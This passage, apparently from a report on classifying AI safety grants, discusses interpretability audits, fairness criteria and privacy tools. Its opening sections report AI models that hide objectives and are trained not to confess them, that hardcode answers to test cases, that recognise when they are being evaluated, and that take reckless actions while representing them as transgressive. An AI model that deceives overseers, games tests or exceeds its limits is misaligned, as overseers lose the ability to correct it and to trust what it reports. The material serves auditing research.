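Researchers need a model with a known problem to test whether such methods help an overseer. Anthropic made one for an "auditing game" in 2025. It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high marks in training without doing what the developers want. Further training taught the model to conceal it. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

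Three out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from only one model, and people can play such a game only once. Anthropic also found in earlier experiments that the interpretability tools that helped an auditor win worked by leading back to the training data that had caused the behavior. In practice, that data might be very rare, or the behavior might not come from any particular data.

Other results were less favorable to sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used them to build probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect something about the text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each of 113 tasks, they used validation data to choose the best probe, first from ordinary methods alone and then with sparse autoencoder probes added. The sparse autoencoder probes won on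 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered overall performance. Adding them also brought no meaningful improvement when training data were scarce or lopsided. In direct comparisons, they did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the labels contained errors or the new text differed from the training text.

This is evidence against sparse autoencoders more than against the whole approach. The ordinary probes that did as well or better also used the model's activations, so the information was in the activations, but the sparse autoencoder wasn't a better way to extract it.

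*AuditBench* compares more tools on more models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of deferring to users who are wrong, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. With that tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format. The tool used no information about the target model's internals.

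The tools that used the models' internals did worse than this. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The hardest models had learned their behavior from sample conversations and had the most effective training against confessing. On those, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. One technique meant to make models more honest made them report faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

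There were exceptions. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features about AI governance and criticism of government systems, it succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with a tool that wrote the first words of the model's answer, without access to the activations.

Part of the problem was that the agent failed to follow up on useful evidence. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now well behind the frontier, so a stronger model might do better with the same tools. The target models were also artificially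 given a single behavior each through narrow additional training, and such a behavior may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually.

### Interpretability in frontier testing

Developers now use these methods on their strongest models before release. The newest method turns activations directly into sentences. Anthropic trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

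Anthropic tried this method, the natural language autoencoder, on the auditing game. Without seeing the training data, an automated auditor using the method found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the method, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The method therefore improved results on the harder version of the game, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. *AuditBench* also suggests comparing this method with the prompting tools that did best there.

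The descriptions also gave evidence of unspoken evaluation awareness. They contained signs of it 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, although Claude never mentioned it. They contained such signs for 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but for under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. This large gap suggests that the method was detecting something about tests rather than just producing suspicious-sounding text regardless of the input.

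But the descriptions can be wrong. Some mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, which is easy to catch. Errors about the model's reasoning are much harder to check, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Anthropic also says the technique takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

The system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it represented those actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Such analysis helps people distinguish a misunderstanding from knowing misbehavior, which may need a different remedy.

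An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's automated behavioral audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness had changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because a model that recognizes a test might behave better, worse or just more cautiously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

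### What the two lines of research share

Traditional XAI and mechanistic interpretability serve different people. A loan applicant would not benefit from a diagram of thousands of interacting features, and Anthropic says that trained researchers need to interpret the outputs of its older tools carefully. Natural language autoencoders make the results easier to read, but they are still tools for auditors.

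Mechanistic interpretability also has a better claim to faithfulness, meaning that an explanation matches the model's real computation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast older, coarse explanations, such as a picture of the most influential parts of an input, with the more complete causal account that mechanistic interpretability aims at. Researchers can test that account by intervening on the computation. The false details in Anthropic's descriptions show that this method doesn't guarantee accurate results. An explanation in fluent English may be even more persuasive than a clear picture of a bird, so people who use these newer tools need something like the 2018 sanity checks as much as users of the older ones did.

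Input attribution is of limited use for overseeing a system that may mislead its overseers. It can show that a model relied on a particular word in a prompt, but not whether the model took the prompt to be a test. Researchers who study models' internal workings are at least looking for that kind of evidence, and they have found some.

The techniques overlap a good deal. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic used gradient attributions to choose which features of Claude Mythos Preview mattered causally. This is the same kind of calculation as in the loan example, with internal features in place of income and missed payments. Mechanistic interpretability has also been used for fairness. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work from 2024 that used circuits of sparse autoencoder features to find and remove bias in classifiers.

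### Which explainability grants count

An explainability grant that aims to prevent harm meets the broad definition. To meet the narrow one, the project should try to find out what a model computes or whether an explanation of the model is true, and it should use a method that people can apply to highly capable models.

Many grants under the "trustworthy AI" heading fund research that helps people oversee advanced AI. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a page from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, describes a program aimed at the risks of frontier systems. One of its projects uses mechanistic interpretability to detect whether a model has already seen the questions in a test set, and another studies the faithfulness of chains of thought. A third studies "Hawthorne effects" in reasoning models, a term from research on how people change their behavior when they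 are observed.

A grant to explain loan refusals or design a clearer display for radiologists doesn't count as AI safety research, however valuable the result. The TRAILS project studying which explanations restore people's trust after an AI failure doesn't count either. It measures users' reactions, and restoring their trust would make oversight worse if the system weren't trustworthy. A user study could count if it measured, for example, whether an explanation helps people catch a frontier model that is deceiving them.

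General research on attribution methods is the hardest to classify. The 2018 sanity checks should count as AI safety research because they tested whether explanations are faithful, and testers of frontier models still rely on the gradients that passed. A rule based only on the type of system studied would exclude them, since they used image classifiers that were not advanced. ELSA's work on combining explanations of image classifications with a robustness guarantee has a weaker case. It would count if the guarantee could extend to much larger models, and a grant panel would need to see an argument for that in the proposal.

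## Does research on algorithmic fairness reduce the risks of advanced AI?

Some researchers who worry that AI could kill everyone think fairness research bears on that risk, and one of them has rated it well above robustness research as a way to prevent that outcome. The forum commenter who dismissed TRAILS as a social justice project assumed that such work has no bearing on it. Whether the researchers are right depends on what people who study fairness do. Much of their work is mathematics about what treating two groups equally would mean.

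### Fairness criteria that conflict

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would repay a loan, and in group B, 20 would. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The bank can't know who would repay, so it uses a model to decide who gets a loan.

One fairness criterion is equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity. The bank must approve the same share of each group:

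P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

Another is equal error rates. The bank must make mistakes equally often in both groups, counting people who would repay separately from people who would default:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

Say the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, whichever group they belong to. It then has equal error rates, with these results:

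| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Approved but would default | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of the group approved | 50% | 32% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The selection rates differ by 18 percentage points because the groups have different base rates. If p is a group's base rate, t the approval rate for people who would repay and f the rate for people who would default, the bank approves a share pt + (1 − p)f of the group. The gap between the groups is therefore (0.5 − 0.2) × (t − f) = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t = f, and a model with t = f is useless because it approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate.

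The bank could close the gap by approving 18 more people from group B. But only four of the remaining people in that group would repay, so at least 14 of the new borrowers would default. The bank would then approve at least 30 of the 80 defaulters in group B, or 37.5%, compared with 20% in group A.

The last row of the table concerns another criterion, that a decision should mean the same thing for everyone. Here, an approved applicant from group A is much more likely to repay than one from group B. For a model that gives scores instead of decisions, the corresponding requirement is calibration. In each group, for example, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that calibration also rules out equal average scores when base rates differ, because a calibrated model's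 average score for a group equals the group's base rate. The averages here must therefore be 0.5 and 0.2.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the general result that a model can't have both equal error rates and equally accurate predictions for each group unless the base rates are equal or the model predicts outcomes perfectly. Even a perfect model would approve 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, so it would fail the test of equal selection rates.

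Part of the conflict between fairness criteria is avoidable. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a tool's scores can be calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates. When applied to COMPAS, a tool for assessing criminal risk, its procedure removed the imbalance in errors and kept the scores calibrated. The conflict with equal selection rates remains, so someone still has to choose between the criteria.

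### What NSF and Amazon paid for

NSF and Amazon ran a grant program for research on algorithmic fairness, with a round of awards each year from 2020 to 2022. NSF and Amazon each intended to provide about $10 million, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). NSF's last call for proposals set budgets of $600,000 to $1 million per project. NSF's list of awards includes only its own share of each budget, according to its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so adding up the listed awards would understate the program's total funding. The program is now archived, and the US government has since cancelled some fairness grants.

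The methods vary a lot. Among the 11 awards that NSF (2021) announced for the second round, one organizes crowds of people to look for bias in AI systems. Another is theoretical and develops tools to identify which inputs to a medical model, such as a patient's age or weight, may make it perform worse for some subgroup of patients. A third measures and reduces bias in generic image representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture and that many other programs can reuse.

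Most of the harms that motivated the program come from narrow AI systems. Spice (2021), in *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards*, mentions computer vision that works worse for Black people and advertising that shows better-paid jobs only to men. Four arguments connect research on such problems to catastrophic risk.

### Misleading correlations

A model that diagnoses a skin disease could be right for 931 of 950 light-skinned patients but only 20 of 50 dark-skinned ones. Its overall accuracy would be 95.1%, even though its accuracy for the smaller group is 40%. The model might have learned to rely on redness, which accompanies the disease on light skin but is harder to see on dark skin. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so it does little to discourage this shortcut. Fairness researchers can instead train the model to minimize its error on whichever group it currently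 serves worst.

Two examples from outside AI show that unfairness can be an ordinary safety failure and can kill people. A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of pulse oximeters, which routinely failed to detect dangerously low oxygen levels in patients with darker skin during the COVID pandemic. Engineers also designed seatbelts around dummies with an average man's build, and women died in crashes at higher rates.

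Advanced AI systems can learn shortcuts too. If people train a model by rating its work, doing the job well and getting a high rating will nearly always coincide. A model that has learned only to get high ratings will look fine on average but go wrong in the rare cases where the highest-rated work isn't good work, which is statistically the same problem as in the skin disease example.

The usual remedy requires researchers to know which groups to check. For example, they can label 50 patients as dark-skinned and check the model's accuracy on them. But no one has a labeled collection of the situations in which a future model's aims will differ from its developers', and a model that recognizes tests may behave well in any situation that researchers construct. Methods that find neglected cases without labels are more promising, particularly if researchers have tried them on large general-purpose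 models.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggests a different technical connection in a reply to a 2020 post by Andrew Critch. On his account, regulators will ask developers to give their systems some vaguely defined property, such as fairness. Developers will then have to work out which behavior has the property, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it keeps doing so in new situations. Making a system honest takes the same steps. Fairness could be a good practice case, but on this account the help runs mainly from alignment research to fairness, and a fairness grant contributes to alignment only if it improves the general method for giving systems such properties.

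### Whose preferences a general model follows

Developers train general-purpose models partly on people's judgments of their answers, and people disagree. If 60% of raters prefer blunt medical advice and 40% prefer gentle advice, a model that always sides with the majority will keep disappointing the same 40%. Preference aggregation is the problem of combining such conflicting preferences into one decision.

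Learning from human preferences has impossibility results of its own. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank answers X, Y and Z. The first group's order is X, Y, Z, the second's is Y, Z, X, and the third's is Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the raters prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. A developer can't reproduce these majorities by giving each answer a single score, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X.

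Some argue that this matters for catastrophic risk because an AI system can perfectly obey the wrong people. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher who replied to Critch, distinguishes aligning one system with one user from aligning AI as a whole with society. In Kosoy's view, if only the first succeeds, a small minority might gain absolute power, or factions might go to war. Kosoy adds that a few powerful systems acting for everyone could amplify any fault in how people's preferences were combined. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, describes a similar dilemma in which systems that obey their developers concentrate power, while systems that obey their users may lead to something like anarchy.

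Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was skeptical in the same discussion. He argued that firms and governments already have ways of combining their members' interests, and that they could use AI that follows instructions just as individuals could. He also asked why a group that had gained great power through AI would adopt a fairer method of aggregation. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the mathematics alone to prevent a seizure of power. The research is more useful earlier, while developers and governments are still deciding whose judgments should shape general models.

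Preference aggregation is therefore connected to alignment, but it is a small part of fairness research. Critch's post places it in a separate field, computational social choice, which uses algorithms to make group decisions.

### Critch's argument from governance

The most ambitious argument is political. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) rated ten kinds of research by how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch thought computer scientists could help most by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". A governance demand is social or political pressure on developers, such as the demand that AI be fair or not lead to human extinction.

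Lawmakers rarely require something that looks technically impossible. A company can dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the necessary method is ten years away, but this is harder once researchers have published a method that works. Critch saw fairness research as a response to an existing demand. By showing that developers could meet it, researchers would help establish that the public may make demands of AI developers, and later demands could concern extinction.

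The conflict between fairness criteria illustrates part of this. A law that required both equal selection rates and equal error rates would usually be impossible to satisfy, which would give companies a good excuse to ignore it. Legislators who know the mathematics can choose a requirement that companies can meet.

These are some of Critch's scores for helpfulness:

| Research area | Score | Main reasons |
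|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8/10 | Developers misjudge their systems less often, and rival institutions and countries can cooperate more easily |
| Accountability | 8/10 | Researchers who want accountable AI systems may come to want accountable AI companies |
| Fairness | 6/10 | It meets an existing demand and makes researchers think about society as a whole |
| Out-of-distribution robustness (coping with conditions unlike those in training) | 1/10 | Companies will mostly use it to deploy AI sooner |

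Critch also based his fairness score on the idea that researchers who care about fairness might oppose the early release of powerful systems or the concentration of power in a few hands, because it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. But he warned that most fairness research "has not been done with existential safety in mind", and he already considered the field much less neglected than it had been in 2015.

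The scores are Critch's opinions from 2020, and he called them "entirely subjective". In later replies he defended the reasoning without revising the numbers, and said he thought catastrophes were more likely to arise from the interaction of many systems and institutions than from a single system defying its users. Someone with the opposite view would have little reason to adopt his ranking.

Critch's higher score for fairness than for robustness is hard to justify by effects on deployment. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so better robustness mostly brings the release forward. Christiano replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, in which case some of the improvement reaches the public as a more reliable product. Critch's assumption, if right, could apply to fairness too. A company that holds back a hiring tool because it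 discriminates will release it sooner if researchers fix the problem. NSF gave a related reason for its program with Amazon, saying that society's large-scale acceptance of AI depends on its being trustworthy. The higher score for fairness therefore has to come from its influence on politics and on researchers' attitudes, for which Critch offered impressions but no measurements.

Other replies questioned the political part. Daniel Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or do little for existential safety. For example, established companies sometimes capture a regulator and use it against new competitors. But he accepted that giving more people power over AI companies would probably help, since most people want humanity to survive. Critch answered that existing rules and research were valuable because they had started the process. He also said that people fight less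 when things are fairer.

Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that made medical equipment, doubted that a lack of techniques was holding regulation back. Medical equipment makers must document how they develop and test their products, including diagnostic software that uses AI, and a regulator can inspect the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could impose the same duties on developers of other powerful AI systems without any new research on fairness, accountability or interpretability.

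Holtman's objection is convincing for paperwork and audits. It is weaker for demands such as proof that a frontier model has no hidden objectives, because auditors still can't reliably find such objectives. Critch's argument works best for demands like this, which current techniques can't meet, but there it supports interpretability research more than fairness research.

His argument is also hard to use for sorting grants, because it applies to nearly any successful fairness project and to research that helps companies comply with any other popular AI regulation. Someone who accepts it in full would count almost the entire NSF-Amazon program as safety research, including a project on fair auctions and marketing.

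### Discrimination on a larger scale

Unfairness could also become catastrophic by spreading across institutions. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 30% of the reliable applicants from some group, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five refuse the same reliable applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If all five buy the same model and it gives each bank the same answer, the chance is 30%. Now suppose related models also decide who gets a job, a home, medical care or bail. Someone misjudged by one system may have nowhere else to turn, and later systems may count the resulting poverty against them.

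One of the 2021 awards addresses part of this problem by supporting research on the long-term effects of decision systems that interact with people repeatedly. This research is more relevant to advanced AI than correcting a single lending model, because it concerns what happens when institutions hand whole sequences of decisions to such systems.

Still, a society can usually correct widespread discrimination. Discrimination comes closer to the catastrophes in the narrow definition if people permanently lose the power to correct it, for instance because AI systems run the courts and the police and are no longer accountable to the public. Equalizing error rates helps if the people in charge want a fair system and have made a mistake, but not if they are using the system to exclude a group on purpose.

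*Risk of What*, written by specialists in ordinary safety, supports extending AI safety to psychological harm. It opposes adding systemic harms as such, because safety engineers would then have to guard against a huge range of undesirable outcomes, which their methods for identifying and measuring risks couldn't handle. This is an objection to making engineers responsible for systemic harms, and other researchers could still study them.

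### The case against counting, and the grants that survive it

Most fairness grants fund research on systems that couldn't cause a catastrophe. NSF's list of the 13 fairness awards for 2022, worth up to $9.5 million, includes projects on graduate admissions, risk scores in juvenile justice, speech recognition and the care of critically ill patients. None of the titles mentions misuse or the loss of human control. Proposals were due in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

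If every algorithmic fairness project succeeded completely, banks, courts and hospitals would make fairer decisions, which would be a large benefit. But a frontier model that deceived its overseers would be no easier to catch, and a frontier model would be just as useful to someone who wanted help with a biological weapon. Scores on bias benchmarks correlate only weakly with a model's capability, so removing bias is a separate task from improving AI in general. It is also separate from alignment, because a system that harmed everyone would satisfy the fairness criteria of equal selection rates and equal error rates.

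This is a good reason to leave most fairness grants out of a narrow total. But a grant to develop ways to detect or remove misleading correlations without labeled groups should count if the researchers test them on general-purpose models or explain why the results should carry over. Research on combining conflicting preferences when training general-purpose models should also count, as should studies of how society could keep the power to correct AI systems that run its institutions.

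Of the three awards described earlier, the one on medical models has the weakest claim to being AI safety research, because it is about choosing patient attributes for a specialized task. The work on image representations has a stronger claim because its methods are meant to generalize across many applications, but it would still have to address something more dangerous than biased vision software to meet the narrow definition. Crowd audits could qualify if the crowds examined frontier models and looked for dangerous behavior as well as bias, but an audit of a job advertisement system wouldn't, even if it used the same website and volunteers.

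## Does privacy-preserving machine learning bear on catastrophic risk?

Most privacy grants, like most fairness grants, fund work that protects people from harm by ordinary AI systems. But privacy techniques also have uses that bear on catastrophic risk. A technique that keeps a patient's records secret can also keep a company's model secret while outsiders test it, or a country's data center secret while a rival checks what the country is training. Privacy methods mostly don't stop models from learning dangerous facts.

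### Four techniques

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of an analysis. Let M be an analysis with some randomness in it, such as the training of a model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so a result that has a 10% chance without a patient's record has at most a 27.2% chance with the record. The chance also can't fall below 3.7%, because the inequality holds with D and D′ swapped. An insurer who is 50% sure that the patient is in the data can become at most 73% sure after seeing the result, because the odds can rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1.

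A hospital can meet this standard by adding noise. Suppose it publishes the number of its patients with diabetes, plus a random error whose probability falls by a factor of e for every unit of distance from zero. The true count is 412 with a certain patient included and 411 without. Any number the hospital might publish is at most e times as likely under one count as under the other.

Federated learning leaves the data where they are. Two hospitals can each train a copy of a model on their own patients' data and send a central server only the changes to the model's weights. If a hospital with 100 patients would raise some weight by 0.4 and one with 300 patients would leave it unchanged, the server raises it by the weighted average, 0.1. The changes can still reveal something about patients, so developers may add differential privacy. Google combined the two methods for its phone keyboard,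 Gboard, in work cited by *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

Computation on encrypted data lets a server work with numbers it can't read. In a simple scheme, two hospitals disguise their case counts, 12 and 7, by adding secret random numbers, 530 and 264. The server adds the disguised counts, 542 and 271, and gets 813. Someone who knows only the sum of the secret numbers, 794, can subtract it to get the true total, 19, without learning either hospital's count. Homomorphic encryption also allows multiplication, which neural networks need, but it is much slower than computing on unencrypted data.

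A secure enclave is a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. In a process called attestation, the chip also signs a statement of which program is running, so people elsewhere can check the program before sending it secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that enclaves slow Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, by under 5%. However, users must trust whoever made the chip.

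### Protecting the people in the data

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* sorted a sample of NSF's AI grants and found rapid growth in privacy funding. It describes the privacy category as projects to make AI systems "less privacy-invading" and gives the example of an algorithm that lets a model learn a behavior without using private data.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate copying, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy copied some of the text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in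 *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, object that this test probably missed the sequences most prone to memorization. The protection also lowers VaultGemma's performance to about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

People whose medical histories are in the training text have good reason to want privacy-preserving machine learning. But a model that can't recite anyone's medical history could still help an attacker or evade oversight.

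### Does privacy keep dangerous knowledge out?

Differentially private training caps how far each example can push the model's weights and then adds noise. Say the cap is 1 and the noise is usually around 10. One document's push is too small to stand out from the noise, but if 1,000 documents explain the same fact, their pushes can add up to 1,000 and the model learns it. The method is meant to allow this. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) requires a privacy-preserving analysis to reveal useful information about the population.

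The formal guarantee weakens with repetition too. When the same content appears in k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. With ε = 2 and seven copies, the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. A fact that appears in hundreds of textbooks has even less protection.

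VaultGemma did learn facts, answering 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 6% for an older GPT-2 model of similar size and 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters. It learned less than Gemma 3 in general, and nothing in the method singles out dangerous knowledge. Differential privacy might keep a model from learning a dangerous detail that appears in a single document, but a developer who knew which document that was could delete the document.

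Deleting documents before training works surprisingly well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training set, and then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did badly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

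These models are small, and filtering did not stop them from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which matters for any model with a search tool. None of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with such prompts. The evidence on size is encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Developers of biological models have also used filtering, leaving certain viral data out of Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

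Unlearning is a more plausible privacy method than differential privacy for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. It tries to undo the effect of chosen training data, such as records that someone has asked to have deleted. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term, defines success as producing a model roughly equivalent to one retrained without those data. By that standard, unlearning removes a capability only if the remaining data wouldn't have taught it. For example, a developer could perfectly unlearn one virology paper and still have a model that learned the same thing from other papers.

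*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reviews evidence that many current unlearning methods suppress a model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge, and that a little further training can bring the answers back, sometimes even training on unrelated, harmless text. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own method and recommends it only where no one will train the model further. Such methods could be good enough for a company that keeps its weights secret, but not for a model that anyone can download.

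### Testing a model without seeing it

To test a secret model, an outside evaluator normally has to either send its questions to the developer, who could train on them, or have the developer send over the model, which someone could copy. An enclave can avoid both risks by holding the model and the questions and releasing only the results.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. According to Trask and colleagues, the test used GPT-2, which was already public, and five rows of biology data. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes. The computer ran for just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time reviewing and approving the code.

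The first test with real secrets came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind put a Gemini model in an enclave on Google's cloud, where the evaluators couldn't see its weights and Google couldn't see their prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model that Google DeepMind had declared ready for large-scale use in July 2025. So the pilot shows that two organizations can run a double-blind evaluation with assets they want to protect, but it doesn't show that they can do so with a frontier model.

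*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, says current enclaves are typically impractical for the most powerful models because their weights take up several terabytes. It also warns that enclaves give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters when the developer owns the building, as Google did here. The risk seems small for benchmark questions, but a government with classified questions about weapons might want to use a building the developer doesn't own.

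Secret questions prevent a developer from preparing a model for them, deliberately or by accident, but the model may still recognize that it is being tested. Someone must also check that the company deploys the same model that passed. Zero-knowledge proofs could provide this check, because they can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights. Generating these proofs has taken many orders of magnitude more computation than producing the answer itself, though the workshop summary reports that the gap has been closing over the past two years.

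### Checking a treaty without spying

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Governments may one day agree to limit the training of dangerous models, and each will want proof that the others comply. But a state will probably refuse if it must reveal its models and code to prove compliance.

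*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this. As a data center runs, verified hardware computes a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data and programs in use. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it wouldn't match if the state later substituted different data. The state then submits the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both sides built and inspected. Software there confirms that the data match the code and runs the agreed tests, and only the results leave the data center. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data centers today but could after five years of serious effort.

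*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives more detail about what could go wrong. It describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in a finished chip's hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Attaching separate devices to existing chips would avoid that expense, but engineers have yet to build and stress-test many of these devices.

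Another limitation of enclaves is that they are better suited to checking a bounded task on one chip than to certifying a whole frontier training run, which spreads over thousands of chips (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. This makes privacy-preserving research less necessary, but inspectors may see things a state would rather hide, and privacy tools would make it easier to let them in.

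### Protecting the weights

Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. Enclaves help prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted outside the sealed part of the chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes commercial systems that use enclaves to hide weights from the cloud company running the model. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* sets out a public research program to prevent attacks including weight theft and AI agents undermining security measures.

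### When privacy hides the wrong things

The same commercial systems hide users' inputs from the model's provider. This protects a patient asking about a diagnosis, but it would also protect someone seeking help with a cyberattack. O'Brien and colleagues list the ability to monitor inputs and outputs as one of the safety advantages of models with secret weights. A fully private service loses this ability. A provider could run a misuse detector inside the enclave and release only an alert. That would catch familiar kinds of misuse, but staff couldn't read the conversations to discover new kinds or notice that several accounts were working together.

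Training could also escape notice. Methods developed for federated learning, which train one model across many sites without constant communication, could help a developer split a large training run among small data centers. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that such decentralized training will become efficient, which would require inspectors to cover small sites too. Baker and colleagues list large, scattered collections of chips among the things a verification system must find. Encryption can keep a cloud company from seeing what a customer is training, although the company would still know how many chips the customer rented and how much power they drew.

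This objection doesn't cancel the benefits, because designs differ in whose data they hide and from whom. A test is more credible if Google can't read the accredited evaluator's prompts, but hiding an anonymous customer's prompts from Google removes a safeguard. A grant panel can ask applicants which of these their system would allow.

### Which privacy grants count

Under the narrow definition, whether a privacy grant counts depends on whose secrets the project protects, and from whom.

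| Type of grant | Counts under the narrow definition? |
|---|---|
| Private training on patients', customers' or phone users' data | No |
| Outside testing of secret frontier models | Yes |
| Verification of limits on large-scale training | Yes |
| Protection of frontier models' weights | Yes |
| Filtering or unlearning of personal data | No, unless the project also tests the method on dangerous capabilities |
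| Filtering or unlearning of dangerous capabilities | Yes, and more convincingly if the project tries to restore them |
| Private use of powerful models with no check for misuse | No, and it may add to the risk |
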